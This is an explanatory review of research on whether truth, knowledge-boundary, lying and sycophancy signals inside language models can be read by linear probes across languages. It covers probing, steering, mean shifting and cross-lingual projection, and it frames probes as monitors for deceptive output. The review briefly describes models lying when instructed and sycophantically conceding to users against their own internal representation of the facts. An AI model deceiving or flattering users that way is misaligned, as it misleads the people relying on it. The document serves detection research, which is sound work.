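# Do Honesty-Related Internal Representations Generalize Across Languages in Language Models?

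## What would it mean for a model's honesty to be represented in the same way in every language?

A large language model is a neural network trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next. Developers then fine-tune it into an assistant, a stage called post-training. While the model processes a sentence, its internal numbers carry information that need not appear in its answer. Researchers have found signals in these numbers that track whether a statement is true, whether the model can answer a question, and whether it is giving in to a user who is wrong. They found most of these signals using English text.

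It is less clear whether the same signals exist in the same form in other languages. If they do, a detector built on English could monitor a conversation in Khmer, and training a model to be honest in English might make it more honest in every language. If the signals are partly separate, neither follows. The question matters most for low-resource languages, which, unlike English, have little text in the training data, because developers have the least material for building a detector from scratch in those languages.

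### Reading a model's internal state

A model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. The lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the numbers in every token's list, based on that token and the ones before it, but doesn't change the list's length. A token's list after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer. After the last layer, a matrix converts the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores determine the next token. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) studied Meta's Llama-2 family, in which the smallest model has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per hidden state, and the largest has 80 layers and 8,192 numbers.

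A hidden state of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. To find out whether a property such as truth has a place in that space, researchers collect hidden states for sentences with known labels and train a small classifier on them, called a probe. The usual probe is linear. It computes a score

s(x) = w · x + b,

where x is the hidden state, w is a list of learned weights and b is a constant, and it labels the sentence true when the score is above zero. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, spells out a consequence that matters for comparing languages: the probe registers only the component of x that lies along w, so a hidden state can move any distance at right angles to w without changing the score. The simplest linear probe, the mass-mean probe, sets w to the average hidden state of true statements minus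 the average of false ones. A direction along which true and false statements separate is a truth direction.

Two common measures of a probe's performance are accuracy and AUROC. Accuracy is the share of statements that fall on the correct side of the probe's threshold. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the chance that the probe scores a random true statement higher than a random false one, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. An AUROC near 0 means that the probe nearly always scores false statements above true ones, not that the signal is absent. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports values of about 0 for some early-layer probes that were trained on plain statements and then tested on the same statements with a "not" added.

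A probe's score also has to be higher than what a classifier can get from wording alone. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) estimates this baseline with classifiers that use only word sequences, and they do little better than chance on most of the true/false datasets it examines. In one case, the training data compared the sizes of numbers and the test data were statements about Spanish–English translation. The word-sequence classifiers scored 0.49, while published probes on two Llama-2 models scored 0.97.

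Cross-lingual transfer is how well something learned or measured in one language works in another without further training. For a probe, that usually means training it on English and testing it, unchanged, on another language. The natural comparison is the same-language baseline, which is the score of a probe trained and tested in that other language. If an English-trained probe scores 0.75 on Khmer, the loss from transfer is 0.20 when a Khmer-trained probe scores 0.95, and zero when the Khmer-trained probe also scores 0.75.

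A probe only reads a model's hidden states, so it can succeed on a direction that has no effect on what the model writes. Researchers therefore also use steering, which means adding a vector to the hidden states while the model runs and checking whether its behaviour changes. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) used steering to show that a single direction extracted from English could turn affirmative statements negative, and the reverse, in all four languages of the study. Adding negation worked in 48% to 100% of cases and removing it in 77% to 99%, depending on the model and the language. The study tested negation, but a similar result for honesty would show that an honesty direction is shared across languages and affects what the model writes.

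### What counts as honesty

Work on honesty in language models covers at least four properties, and a model can have one without another.

Truth is a property of a statement. "Canberra is the capital of Australia" is true no matter who wrote it. A truth probe tests whether the model's hidden states differ between true statements like this one and false ones, which does not require the model to assert anything.

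A model's knowledge boundary separates the questions it can answer from those it cannot, including questions that rest on a false premise. *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages* (Xiao, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "When did Google release ChatGPT?", which has no correct date because OpenAI released it. The paper's test suite also has questions about invented entities, as well as ordinary true and false statements, so in practice the knowledge-boundary category overlaps with truth. A model that answers a question beyond its boundary tends to hallucinate, meaning that it gives a fluent but factually wrong answer, which need not be a lie.

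A model lies only if it states a falsehood while its hidden states carry the correct answer, for instance because the prompt told it to deceive. A probe that does well at detecting truth may do badly at detecting lies. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) describes earlier work in which probes followed the answer the model was supposed to give rather than the facts when a prompt explicitly ordered deception. The paper uses similar scenarios to check whether a probe detects literal truth or honesty in context.

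Sycophancy is agreeing with a user, or giving way to one, at the expense of accuracy. Suppose a model correctly names Canberra as Australia's capital, the user insists on Sydney, and the model concedes. The model may still internally represent Canberra as the correct answer, and its concession to pressure could depend on quite different internal features. Evidence that truth has a common representation across languages therefore does not establish whether sycophancy does too, and there is much less direct multilingual evidence on sycophancy.

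In all four cases, a model's output can differ from what it encodes. *Fair Fact-Checking* (Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026) asked models for verdicts on claims in eight languages. In Arabic, the verdicts of a three-billion-parameter Llama model had an AUROC of 0.523, barely better than guessing, but a linear probe on its hidden states reached 0.871. Poor answers in a language are therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the internal signal in that language.

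### How one model handles many languages

There is some reason to expect a model to share representations across languages. About 90% of Llama-2's training text was English and only 0.13% was Chinese, yet the model works in Chinese. To see how, Wendler and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's final matrix to hidden states from earlier layers to get a word prediction at each layer. For example, they prompted the model to translate the French word "fleur" into Chinese. The lens produced nothing sensible in the first half of the layers. In the middle layers it produced the English word "flower", and the Chinese word replaced it only near the end. In the 80-layer model, these changes came at around layers 40 and 70.

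This result gave rise to the three-phase account of multilingual processing, in which early layers handle the input in its own language, middle layers work with concepts that languages share, and final layers convert the result into words of the output language. Xiao and colleagues interpret their probing results as support for this account. If it is right, an honesty signal common to all languages should be easiest to find in the middle layers.

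Researchers disagree about how neutral the middle layers are. Wendler and colleagues argued that the model works with concepts rather than translating everything into English first, and that those concepts lie closer to English words than to words in other languages because English dominated training. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) goes further and describes the space as largely English-centric. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, tested whether English is necessary by training small models on controlled mixtures of five languages. They broke each model's computation into features, which are patterns that switch on for particular kinds of input, and measured how evenly each feature fired across languages. The most evenly shared features were in the middle layers whether English made up 90%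 or 20% of the training text. A 12-layer model trained only on French, German, Arabic and Chinese had the same profile, with a peak at layers five and six. A four-layer model did not, so the pattern may need a certain depth.

Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, object to the clean division into phases. They trained classifiers to identify a sentence's language, out of about 200, from the hidden states of the 16-layer Llama 3.2 1B. The average F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.91 at the first layer and never fell below 0.88. They also compared the same European Parliament sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and French. Even at layer 8, at least 98% of the sentences in each language lay closest to that language's average. The middle layers of this model therefore still encode the input's language.

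That does not rule out shared concepts, as Martins and Dunn acknowledge. Language could occupy some directions in the space and truth others, in which case language would not affect a truth probe. In *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022) compared hidden states for 88 languages in XLM-R, a model that fills in missing words. Each language formed its own cloud of points. Once they subtracted each cloud's average, the clouds nearly coincided in the middle layers. From layer six to layer eleven, the remaining differences were equivalent, on average, to a rotation of less than five degrees or a stretch of less than 1.6 times. This suggests that much of the difference between languages is in the positions of their clouds. However, these figures are averages over hundreds of dimensions, and any single dimension, including truth, could be rotated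 further.

The best-developed precedent for shared features outside honesty comes from grammar. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) studied Llama-3-8B, whose training text was more than 90% English, and Aya-23-8B, which was designed for 23 languages. They trained sparse autoencoders at layer 16, the middle of each model. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, where each feature is a fixed direction. They also trained probes for number, gender, tense and other grammatical concepts in each of 23 languages, and identified the 32 features that most influenced each probe.

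For a given concept, up to half of those features were the same across languages. One feature ranked among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. The researchers deleted the shared features to check that the probes depended on them. In Llama 3, removing every feature that at least two languages shared lowered the probes' average performance to 61%, close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter lowered it to 64%, so the probes relied mostly on a small group of very general features. Brinkmann and colleagues also forced single features to high or low values while the model was translating. This often changed the grammar of the output as intended, for example from present to past tense, and seldom disturbed other grammatical properties. Some attempts failed, and extreme values sometimes produced nonsense.

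Even with an overlap of up to half, many features are not common to all languages, and experiments on grammaticality as a whole have also had mixed results. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, trained a probe on English to tell well-formed sentences from garbled ones. When they tested it on other languages in Google's Gemma-2-9B, its AUROC ranged from 0.65 in Russian to 0.83 in Swedish. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, found that English probes lost little performance on other languages in Llama models but failed far more often in OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B, so how much is shared can depend on the model as well as the language.

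### Same direction, offset, rotation or no signal

"The same in every language" could mean several things geometrically. A made-up example with two numbers per hidden state, instead of thousands, shows how they differ. True English statements lie at (1, 0) and false ones at (−1, 0), and the English probe labels a statement true when its first coordinate is above zero. A second language, with equally many true and false statements, could relate to English in four ways.

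| Relation to English | True / false statements | English probe, accuracy | English probe, AUROC | Same-language baseline, AUROC | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction | (1, 0) / (−1, 0) | 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 | None needed |
| Same direction with an offset | (3, 2) / (1, 2) | 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 | Mean shifting |
| Rotated direction | (0, 1) / (0, −1) | 50% | 0.5 | 1.0 | Linear map |
| Missing signal | (0, 0) / (0, 0) | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | None |

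With an offset, the step from false to true is exactly what it is in English, two units along the first coordinate, but the whole language sits elsewhere. The probe gives true statements a score of 3 and false ones a score of 1. Both are above zero, so it labels everything true and is right half the time. Its ranking is nonetheless perfect. Mean shifting repairs the problem by moving every hidden state of the second language by a constant:

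x′ = x + (μ_English − μ_other),

where μ is a language's average hidden state. Here the averages are (0, 0) and (2, 2), and subtracting (2, 2) puts the points back at (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The method needs no truth labels. It does need comparable samples: if the second language's sample held mostly true statements, the average would drift towards them and the correction would overshoot.

Something similar happens within English. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that when the style of medical questions became less like a textbook's, probes kept their ranking but the scale of their scores changed, so a threshold tuned on one style did not work for another.

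With a quarter-turn rotation, true and false statements both get a score of 0 from the English probe. Every comparison is a tie and AUROC falls to 0.5. Mean shifting is no help, because the average is already (0, 0). What works is a linear map that turns (0, 1) into (1, 0) and (0, −1) into (−1, 0). Linear projection is the usual way to find one. Researchers take translated pairs of sentences, stack the hidden states into matrices X_English and X_other, and choose the matrix W that makes

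‖X_English − X_other W‖²

as small as possible. Xiao and colleagues leave W unrestricted. Ahmad and colleagues subtract the averages first and then allow only maps that preserve distances, such as rotations, so that the map cannot improve the score by discarding part of the signal.

Rotations in real models can be smaller than ninety degrees. If the direction turns by an angle θ, the gap between true and false scores is multiplied by cos θ, so a 30-degree turn leaves 87% of it. Past ninety degrees, the ranking reverses and AUROC drops below 0.5. Tsatsos found that smaller turns can have little effect, although the study used English prompts and probes for harmful requests, and compared models instead of languages. When developers fine-tuned a base model into a chat or reasoning model, the relevant direction turned by 17 to 35 degrees, and the old probe's AUROC on the main test set changed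 by between −0.011 and +0.027. A transfer score can therefore be high even when the direction has moved noticeably.

If the signal is missing in the second language, the representations of true and false statements coincide there, and no map can separate them. The English probe's AUROC is 0.5, as it would be if the signal had rotated by a quarter turn. Researchers can distinguish these cases with a probe trained in the second language, which succeeds only if the signal is present. In an intermediate case, the second language has its own signal with no fixed relation to the English one. A probe trained in that language succeeds, so on a single dataset this case can look like a rotation. To check, researchers can fit a linear map on some translated statements and test it on others, such as statements about a new topic, where a map for a true rotation should still work.

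The metric a study reports therefore limits what the study can show. Xiao and colleagues mainly use accuracy. Low accuracy in a new language could equally reflect an offset, a rotation or a missing signal, and it takes mean shifting and a same-language baseline to narrow down the cause. An offset alone cannot lower AUROC when the read-out is linear because, as Ahmad and colleagues note, a pure shift then leaves any ranking measure unchanged. (A shift in a middle layer can still alter the model's own verdict, because the layers that follow are not linear.) Ignoring offsets is useful for studying geometry but less so for using the probe as a detector, which requires a threshold. In the offset example, a probe with a perfect AUROC, run at its English threshold, would classify every false statement in the second language as true.

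## Is there a single truth direction even within English?

Truth probes can fail when moved from one set of English statements to another, sometimes completely. So when a probe trained on English does badly on Swahili, that doesn't by itself show that the model represents truth differently in Swahili. Researchers can attribute the failure to language only after ruling out the causes that already operate within English.

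### The case for one direction

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, made an influential early case that language models have a general truth direction. They assembled sets of short, unambiguous English statements about things a model was very likely to have learned. Each set had one topic and one template. One was about which countries cities are in ("The city of Baghdad is in China"), another was about the meanings of Spanish words, and others compared two numbers written as words. The city and translation sets also had versions with "not" inserted. Topic and sentence structure both vary across the sets, so a probe that works on all of them cannot rely on either.

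To find where a model holds this information, they ran Llama-2 models on a prompt ending in a false statement and replaced individual hidden states with those from a run on a true statement. In the 13-billion-parameter model, replacing the states at the end of the statement, including the one at its full stop, made the answer "TRUE" more likely. They used the hidden state at the full stop as the input to their probes.

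The mass-mean probe is theirs. In symbols:

θ = μ_true − μ_false,  p(x) = σ(θ · x)

Here μ is an average hidden state, and σ converts the score into a number between 0 and 1. The more common method, logistic regression, finds the weights that best separate the training examples. If another feature overlaps with truth, logistic regression tilts the boundary to reduce the interference, so its weights no longer point along the truth direction. The tilt helps on further statements of the same kind. For those, Marks and Tegmark corrected their own probe in a similar way by scoring θ · Σ⁻¹x, where Σ is a covariance matrix that records how hidden states vary around their class average. They dropped the correction when testing on a different dataset.

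In the transfer described earlier, Marks and Tegmark's probes trained on number comparisons classified Spanish–English translations with over 95% accuracy in the models with 13 and 70 billion parameters. Probes on the 7-billion-parameter model generalized less well. Marks and Tegmark also checked whether the probes were only detecting how plausible a text was. Among plain translations, truth had a correlation of 0.95 with the log probability that the largest model gave the text. The correlation was −0.89 among negated translations, because the matching word remains likely even after "does not mean". Probes trained to tell likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some of the negated datasets, so plausibility cannot explain the transfer.

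They then steered the models by adding θ to the hidden states of false translations. They scored the effect on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model called the false translations true as confidently as real truths. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a mass-mean direction from the cities and their negations scored 0.85, and 0.97 for the reverse change, from true to false. A logistic regression direction from the same training data scored 0.33 and 0.52, although it classified the translations with very similar accuracy.

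*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) uses a one-layer toy model to show one way a text predictor could develop a truth direction. In the training data, true statements tended to appear alongside other true statements and false ones alongside false ones, so identifying the kind of text helped the model predict what came next. The model memorized individual facts within a few steps, and only much later learned to separate true from false along a line. This mechanism gives a reason for a truth signal to spread across topics that appear in the same text, but less reason for it to spread across languages that seldom appear together.

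### Negation

Levinstein and Herrmann showed that early probes trained on plain statements failed on the same statements with a "not" added. Marks and Tegmark suggested that a model may represent how closely two things, such as Beijing and China, are associated. A probe could learn this association instead of truth, because close association and truth go together in plain statements. It would then get "Beijing is not in China" wrong, since the association is still strong but the statement is false.

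Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, turned this into a geometric model. They took plain and negated statements on six topics and approximated each hidden state, at layer 12 of Llama 3 8B, as

x ≈ μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P.

In this formula, μ is the average for the statement's dataset, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is the statement's polarity, +1 if it is plain and −1 if it is negated. The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true for both plain and negated statements. The polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, points from false to true for plain statements and from true to false for negated ones. Bürger and colleagues fitted both vectors on five topics and tested them on the sixth. Projecting onto t_G separated true from false statements well, whether plain or negated. Projecting onto t_P also worked well for plain statements, but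 it put nearly every negated statement on the wrong side.

The formula also shows when a probe trained on plain statements will fail. In those statements the step from false to true is 2(t_G + t_P), so a mass-mean probe learns the direction t_G + t_P. In negated statements the step is 2(t_G − t_P). The gap between true and false scores there is proportional to

(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = ‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖².

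The probe works on negated statements only if t_G is longer than t_P. If the two vectors are equally long, the gap is zero and the probe does no better than chance. If t_P is longer, the probe ranks false negated statements above true ones.

These differences all appear within a single model, across its layers. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* trained a probe on plain statements about cities at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Between layers 4 and 10, the probe was nearly perfect on plain statements but ranked negated ones backwards, which produced the AUROCs near 0 mentioned earlier. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 0.38 of the variance related to truth and t_G for about 0.1. By layer 12, each accounted for about 0.33. In the middle layers, t_G accounted for more than t_P, and the probe began to work on negated statements as well. Marks and Tegmark had seen the same progression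 in Llama-2-13B, where the directions for statements about cities and for their negations were opposite in early layers, then at right angles, and finally aligned.

The later researchers conclude that the two-dimensional structure appears at one stage of the model's processing and is not a fixed property of how the model represents truth. Bürger and colleagues also found the structure in Gemma 7B and Llama 2 13B, but in each model they chose the layer where true and false statements were furthest apart.

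The fix is to train on both affirmative and negated statements. Bürger and colleagues built a classifier that uses t_G together with an adjustment for polarity. In the first version of their paper, it was 94% accurate on unseen topics, but so was logistic regression trained on the same mixture, which suggests that the accuracy came mostly from the mixed training data. Their method had a larger advantage on less familiar material. It scored 75%, against 70% for logistic regression, on statements joined by "and" or "or", and 95% against 79% on 104 role-play replies in which the model had either lied or told the truth. A revised version of the paper adds a test on German statements.

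Language could have the same effect as polarity. Suppose true and false statements differ along t_G in both English and Swahili, but also along a second direction specific to each language. A probe trained only on English would learn a mixture of t_G and the English-specific direction, and could do badly on Swahili even though t_G exists in both languages. Its failure would show that English data were not enough to isolate the shared direction, but it would not show that no shared direction exists.

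### Different tasks, different directions?

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They had models answer questions from seven datasets and used another model to mark the answers. They trained probes on the hidden state at the end of each answer to predict whether the answer was correct. The correctness of a model's own answer is a different property from the truth of a statement someone else wrote, because a model can correctly classify a statement as false and still be unable to detect an error in its own arithmetic.

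In Qwen 2.5 7B, probes transferred among three datasets of general-knowledge questions, but probes for biology questions and mathematics problems mostly worked only on the dataset they were trained on. Azizian and colleagues compared probe directions by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Most pairs were below 0.5, while the probes for two of the general-knowledge datasets had a cosine above 0.7. They call the low values near-orthogonal, though a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees rather than 90. They also trained sparse probes, which use only some of the 3,584 numbers in each hidden state, and most pairs had less than 15% of those numbers in common.

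Training on more varied data did not solve the problem. A probe trained on six datasets did substantially worse on the seventh than that dataset's own probe. Azizian and colleagues also used labels from the seventh dataset to find the best weighted combination of the other six directions, but this still did worse than the seventh dataset's own probe. However, a probe trained on all seven did nearly as well as the separate probes. One direction could therefore work for all seven datasets when all were in the training data, but the researchers could not find it from six alone.

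Six datasets may be too few to find a single truth direction. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue that a single boundary between truthful and untruthful hidden states may exist. According to the summary in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, their probes lost about 25% of their accuracy on other datasets when trained on one dataset, but transferred robustly when trained on more than 40.

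The truth direction can also change with difficulty, even when the subject stays the same. *Testing the Limits* includes statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list. On lists of five cities, a probe trained on lists of two had an AUROC of 0.57, while a probe trained on lists of five reached 0.82. The longer lists therefore carried a truth signal, but along a different direction. Because the harder statements were also longer, the experiment could not fully separate the effects of difficulty and length. The paper also found that putting the question "Is the following correct?" before simple facts produced probe directions almost at right angles to those from the facts alone.

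### General and specific directions together

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* offers a way to reconcile these results. It proposes that a model has truth directions at every level of generality, some shared by all kinds of truth, some by a few, and some specific to one. A probe trained on a single domain picks up a mixture of these directions, and whether it transfers to another domain depends on how much of that mixture the two domains share.

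In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one of five kinds of statement worked well on the other four. The five were definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds, and descriptions of ethical or unethical behaviour. The same probes did little better than chance (an AUROC of about 0.55) on sycophantic lies, and also on a dataset in which the prompt asked for dishonest statements, so that a true statement broke the user's expectation. (Post-training appears to move sycophantic lying further from the other truth types.) A single probe trained on all the domains together performed well on every one of them, including those two, so the model has a shared direction that training on one domain at a time did not find.

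They also looked for a geometric measure that would explain which probes transfer. Plain cosine did moderately well. Across pairs of datasets, it accounted for 56% of the variation in transfer AUROC (R² = 0.56). A version called Mahalanobis cosine similarity accounted for 98%:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = (w_Aᵀ Σ w_B) / √[(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A)(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)]

The vectors w_A and w_B are the weights of the two probes, and Σ is now the covariance matrix of the hidden states in the test data. Because a probe's score is w · x plus a constant, the numerator is the covariance between the two probes' scores, and the whole expression is the correlation between those scores over the test statements. It measures how similarly the two probes score real data, whereas plain cosine compares their weights.

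An invented example shows how much the plain cosine and the Mahalanobis cosine can differ. Let w_A = (1, 3) and w_B = (1, −3), and suppose that the hidden states have a variance of 1 in the first coordinate, 0.01 in the second, and no covariance between them. The plain cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, which suggests that the probes are nearly opposite. The Mahalanobis cosine is (1 − 0.09)/(1 + 0.09) ≈ 0.83. The probes differ only in the second coordinate, which hardly varies, so they score almost every statement alike. Real hidden states are rather like this. Those in the study had 8,192 numbers but varied along fewer than 100 effective dimensions, so the weights can differ in thousands of directions with little effect on the scores.

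The figure of 0.98 needs careful interpretation because each domain's own probe was nearly perfect. Its scores closely followed the true/false labels, so any other probe whose scores correlated with them was almost bound to do well. The measure also requires a probe trained on labelled data from the test domain. It could help explain why transfer between languages succeeded or failed, but it could not predict transfer to a language without labels. The result still shows that a low plain cosine between tasks or languages is poor evidence of separate truth signals. This weakens the geometric part of Azizian and colleagues' argument but not the evidence from their poor transfer scores, which they measured directly.

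To show that general and domain-specific directions coexist, the researchers trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the hidden states, and repeated the process. The first direction alone classified 85% to 100% of cases correctly, depending on the domain. After removing the shared directions, they could still train accurate probes for single domains, but these probes did little better than chance on other domains. In a separate steering test on Llama 8B, most domain-specific directions slightly raised the probability of correct answers relative to wrong ones, while the general direction slightly lowered it. The effects were small and the test used only factual questions, but the results suggest that the direction that best detects falsehood across many domains may not be the best one for changing what a model writes.

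### Does the signal depend on familiar wording?

All these experiments move a probe from one dataset to another. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's internal representations still separate true statements from false ones after the wording changes. They altered the statements with typing errors, stray punctuation, unusual word order, negation or translation, and trained a new probe on each altered set, so a low score could not come from reusing a probe whose direction no longer fit. They measured how unfamiliar the text had become by its perplexity, which is high when a model assigns the words low probability.

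Across ten models from four families, true and false statements generally became harder to separate as perplexity rose. Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on simple statements, but this fell as the text became more unusual. AUROC fell most steeply in the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, and hardly at all in Gemma 3 4B. Haller and colleagues conclude that models separate true from false statements by their superficial resemblance to training text.

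Two of the alterations behaved differently. Negation did not harm the retrained non-linear probe, which supports the view that earlier failures on "not" came from the probe rather than from a missing signal. Translation into French and Spanish noticeably lowered the AUROC without measurably raising perplexity, so unfamiliar wording, at least by this measure, does not explain the drop. A machine-translation system produced the sentences, so mistranslated facts may account for part of it.

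If truth signals depend so heavily on wording, probes may be detecting only wording. *How High Is 0.6?* examines this possibility, though not as a direct reply to Haller and colleagues, by computing wording-only baselines, which it calls floors, for Marks and Tegmark's experiments. Within the two number-comparison datasets, the floor is 0.97 to 0.99 because the answer can be predicted from the wording of the numbers, so a high probe score there is very little evidence that the probe detects anything else.

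Transfer between datasets is much stronger evidence. When the classifiers learned from statements about cities, plain and negated, and then faced negated translations, they scored 0.50, which is pure guessing. The published probes scored between 0.96 and 0.99. To put such results on a common scale, the paper divides a probe's lead over the floor by the largest lead possible:

U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

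With a ceiling of 1, this comes to about 0.94 for the transfer from number comparisons to translations, so the probes recovered almost everything that could not be predicted from the wording alone.

Both findings can be true. The floors show that the probes pick up something the model has computed, beyond the words themselves. But the test statements were ordinary English, so the floors do not show that the model would compute it equally well from unfamiliar words. The possibility that it would not is the more worrying one for low-resource languages.

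### What a test between languages has to control

The first safeguard is a same-language baseline. The translation result from Haller and colleagues suggests that a model can form a weaker signal from text in another language. Without the baseline, a study would mistake that weaker signal for a failure to transfer.

The tasks also have to match across languages, because an English probe trained on simple facts could fail on a Swahili school exam for the same reason that it fails on an English one. The cleanest design is to translate the same statements, keeping the prompt and the balance of plain and negated sentences fixed. It should also compare several layers, because a model might separate truth from polarity at a later layer in one language than in another.

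Finally, a study needs its own wording floor, which is the score of a text classifier trained on the English statements and tested on the Swahili ones. City names, numerals and loanwords can stay the same in translation, so this floor may be above chance, especially between related languages that share a script. If the floor were 0.65 and the English probe scored 0.70 on Swahili, the probe's gain over the floor would be only a seventh of the largest possible gain.

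Even with these controls, a poor result for an English-only probe does not settle whether a shared direction exists. The experiments within English suggest training a probe on several languages together and testing it on a language left out of training. A probe that works only on its training languages might have the same weakness as the seven-task probe, which worked on the tasks it was trained on but could not be assumed to work on a new one.

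## Do probes for truth and for the limits of knowledge work across languages?

Linear probes often work across languages, at least in the network's middle layers, but they lose the most accuracy on languages with little training text. The main evidence comes from Xiao and colleagues, who trained probes in up to eight languages, from English to Khmer and Lao, and tested each probe on all the other languages. Earlier, smaller studies covered German, Catalan, and a set of 16 languages that includes Oriya and Burmese, but only the German one includes a test of a truth probe in a language it wasn't trained on.

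### The questions and the probes

Xiao and colleagues built three datasets. One of them, FreshQAParallel, contains questions with true and false premises. Human annotators took an existing English set and, for each question, wrote a counterpart with the opposite kind of premise. Making a true premise false was harder than the reverse. For example, "How many children does Leonardo DiCaprio have?" has no false premise, because the answer can be zero, but a question about the age of his second child has the false premise that he has one. GPT-4o translated the questions into Chinese, Vietnamese, Thai, Indonesian, Malay, Khmer and Lao, and linguists checked the translations. Each language has 1,200 questions.

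SeaRefuse mixes answerable questions with questions about nonexistent people, places, organizations, events and works of art. It covers English, Chinese, Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese, and the questions in each language draw on that language's own sources. To make the unanswerable questions, the researchers either put an invented name into a human-written question or had GPT-4o write new questions about an invented entity. GPT-4o wrote roughly five sixths of the unanswerable test questions, while the answerable ones came from existing collections, so a probe could do well by recognizing GPT-4o's style. Probes on Qwen2.5-7B scored between 93% and 97% on SeaRefuse, but these scores are hard to interpret without a wording-only baseline.

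The third dataset, TrueFalseMultiLang, is an established English set of true and false statements on six topics, translated into Spanish, German, Italian, Portuguese, French, Indonesian and Thai. It has 6,085 statements per language.

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and others used Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-72B. Xiao and colleagues trained one linear probe for each layer and language on the hidden state at the question's last token, then tested it unchanged in each of the other languages. Eight languages give 64 accuracy scores per layer, of which eight are same-language baselines and 56 measure transfer.

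### Where transfer succeeds

Transfer was worst in the early layers, peaked in the middle layers of Llama and somewhat later in Qwen, and fell again in the final layers. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, average accuracy across languages was lowest at the third layer and highest at the 19th. This pattern appeared in models of all sizes, with and without post-training, and it fits the three-phase account.

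Probes also transfer better across languages when they use the last token's hidden state rather than the average over all tokens. Last-token probes had a mean accuracy of 86.8% in their own language and 84.0% in other languages. With the average over all tokens, same-language accuracy hardly changed (86.1%), but accuracy in other languages dropped to 79.5%. One plausible reason is that the average contains more information about individual words, which differ between languages.

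These averages hide large differences between languages. At Qwen2.5-7B's best layer, the English probe's accuracy dropped from 89% on English to 79% on Khmer. Every probe trained on another language scored lowest on Khmer. Part of the English probe's drop may reflect a weaker signal in Khmer, because the 89% baseline comes from training and testing on English, not Khmer.

Xiao and colleagues also looked for a truth direction common to all eight languages. They pooled the hidden states for true and false statements from every language and used linear discriminant analysis, which finds the directions that best separate labelled groups. They ran separate analyses to distinguish languages, true from false statements, and combinations of topic and truth. When they plotted the statements along the resulting axes, the languages formed parallel groups, and a single, nearly flat boundary divided true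 from false in all of them. These languages therefore share a truth direction. But the analysis used truth labels from every language, so the plot does not show that a direction learned from some languages would work in a new one.

### Mean shifting

The poor transfer in early layers could come from an offset, a rotation or a missing signal. To find out how much an offset explains, Xiao and colleagues applied mean shifting. They computed the shift from training questions in the probe's training language and the test language, then ran the unchanged probe on the shifted test questions.

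The researchers also checked whether the averages had to come from translated questions. In an experiment with English, Thai and Chinese, they computed the shift once from translations and once from about 7,000 unrelated SeaRefuse questions per language. These were the average accuracies:

| Layer | No correction | Shift from translated questions | Shift from unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
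| 4 | 53.1% | 75.6% | 72.0% |
| 5 | 66.3% | 78.9% | 77.9% |
| 17 | 85.3% | 86.5% | 86.0% |
| 18 | 86.0% | 86.5% | 86.6% |

At layer 4, the uncorrected probes are barely better than guessing, but adding a constant raises their accuracy by more than 20 points. The early layers must therefore already carry a signal that these three languages largely share but that the offset hides. By layer 18, the offset makes almost no difference. Unrelated questions work nearly as well as translations, which is useful for languages with few translated texts.

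Offsets also occur within a single language. Before testing their truth directions in English, Bürger and colleagues subtracted each topic's average hidden state, just as one would subtract each language's average in multilingual data.

Mean shifting still left a gap to the same-language baselines across all eight languages. Xiao and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to differences in orientation and to some dimensions being more stretched in one language than another.

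### Linear projection

Linear projection can correct for rotation and stretching as well. If the matrices X_source and X_target hold the hidden states of the translated training questions, the least-squares map that Xiao and colleagues used is

W = X_target⁺ X_source,

where ⁺ marks the pseudo-inverse, a substitute for the ordinary inverse that also exists for matrices that are not square. To classify a new question with hidden state x, they computed xW and gave the result to the source-language probe. With this correction, transfer accuracy nearly matched the same-language baselines.

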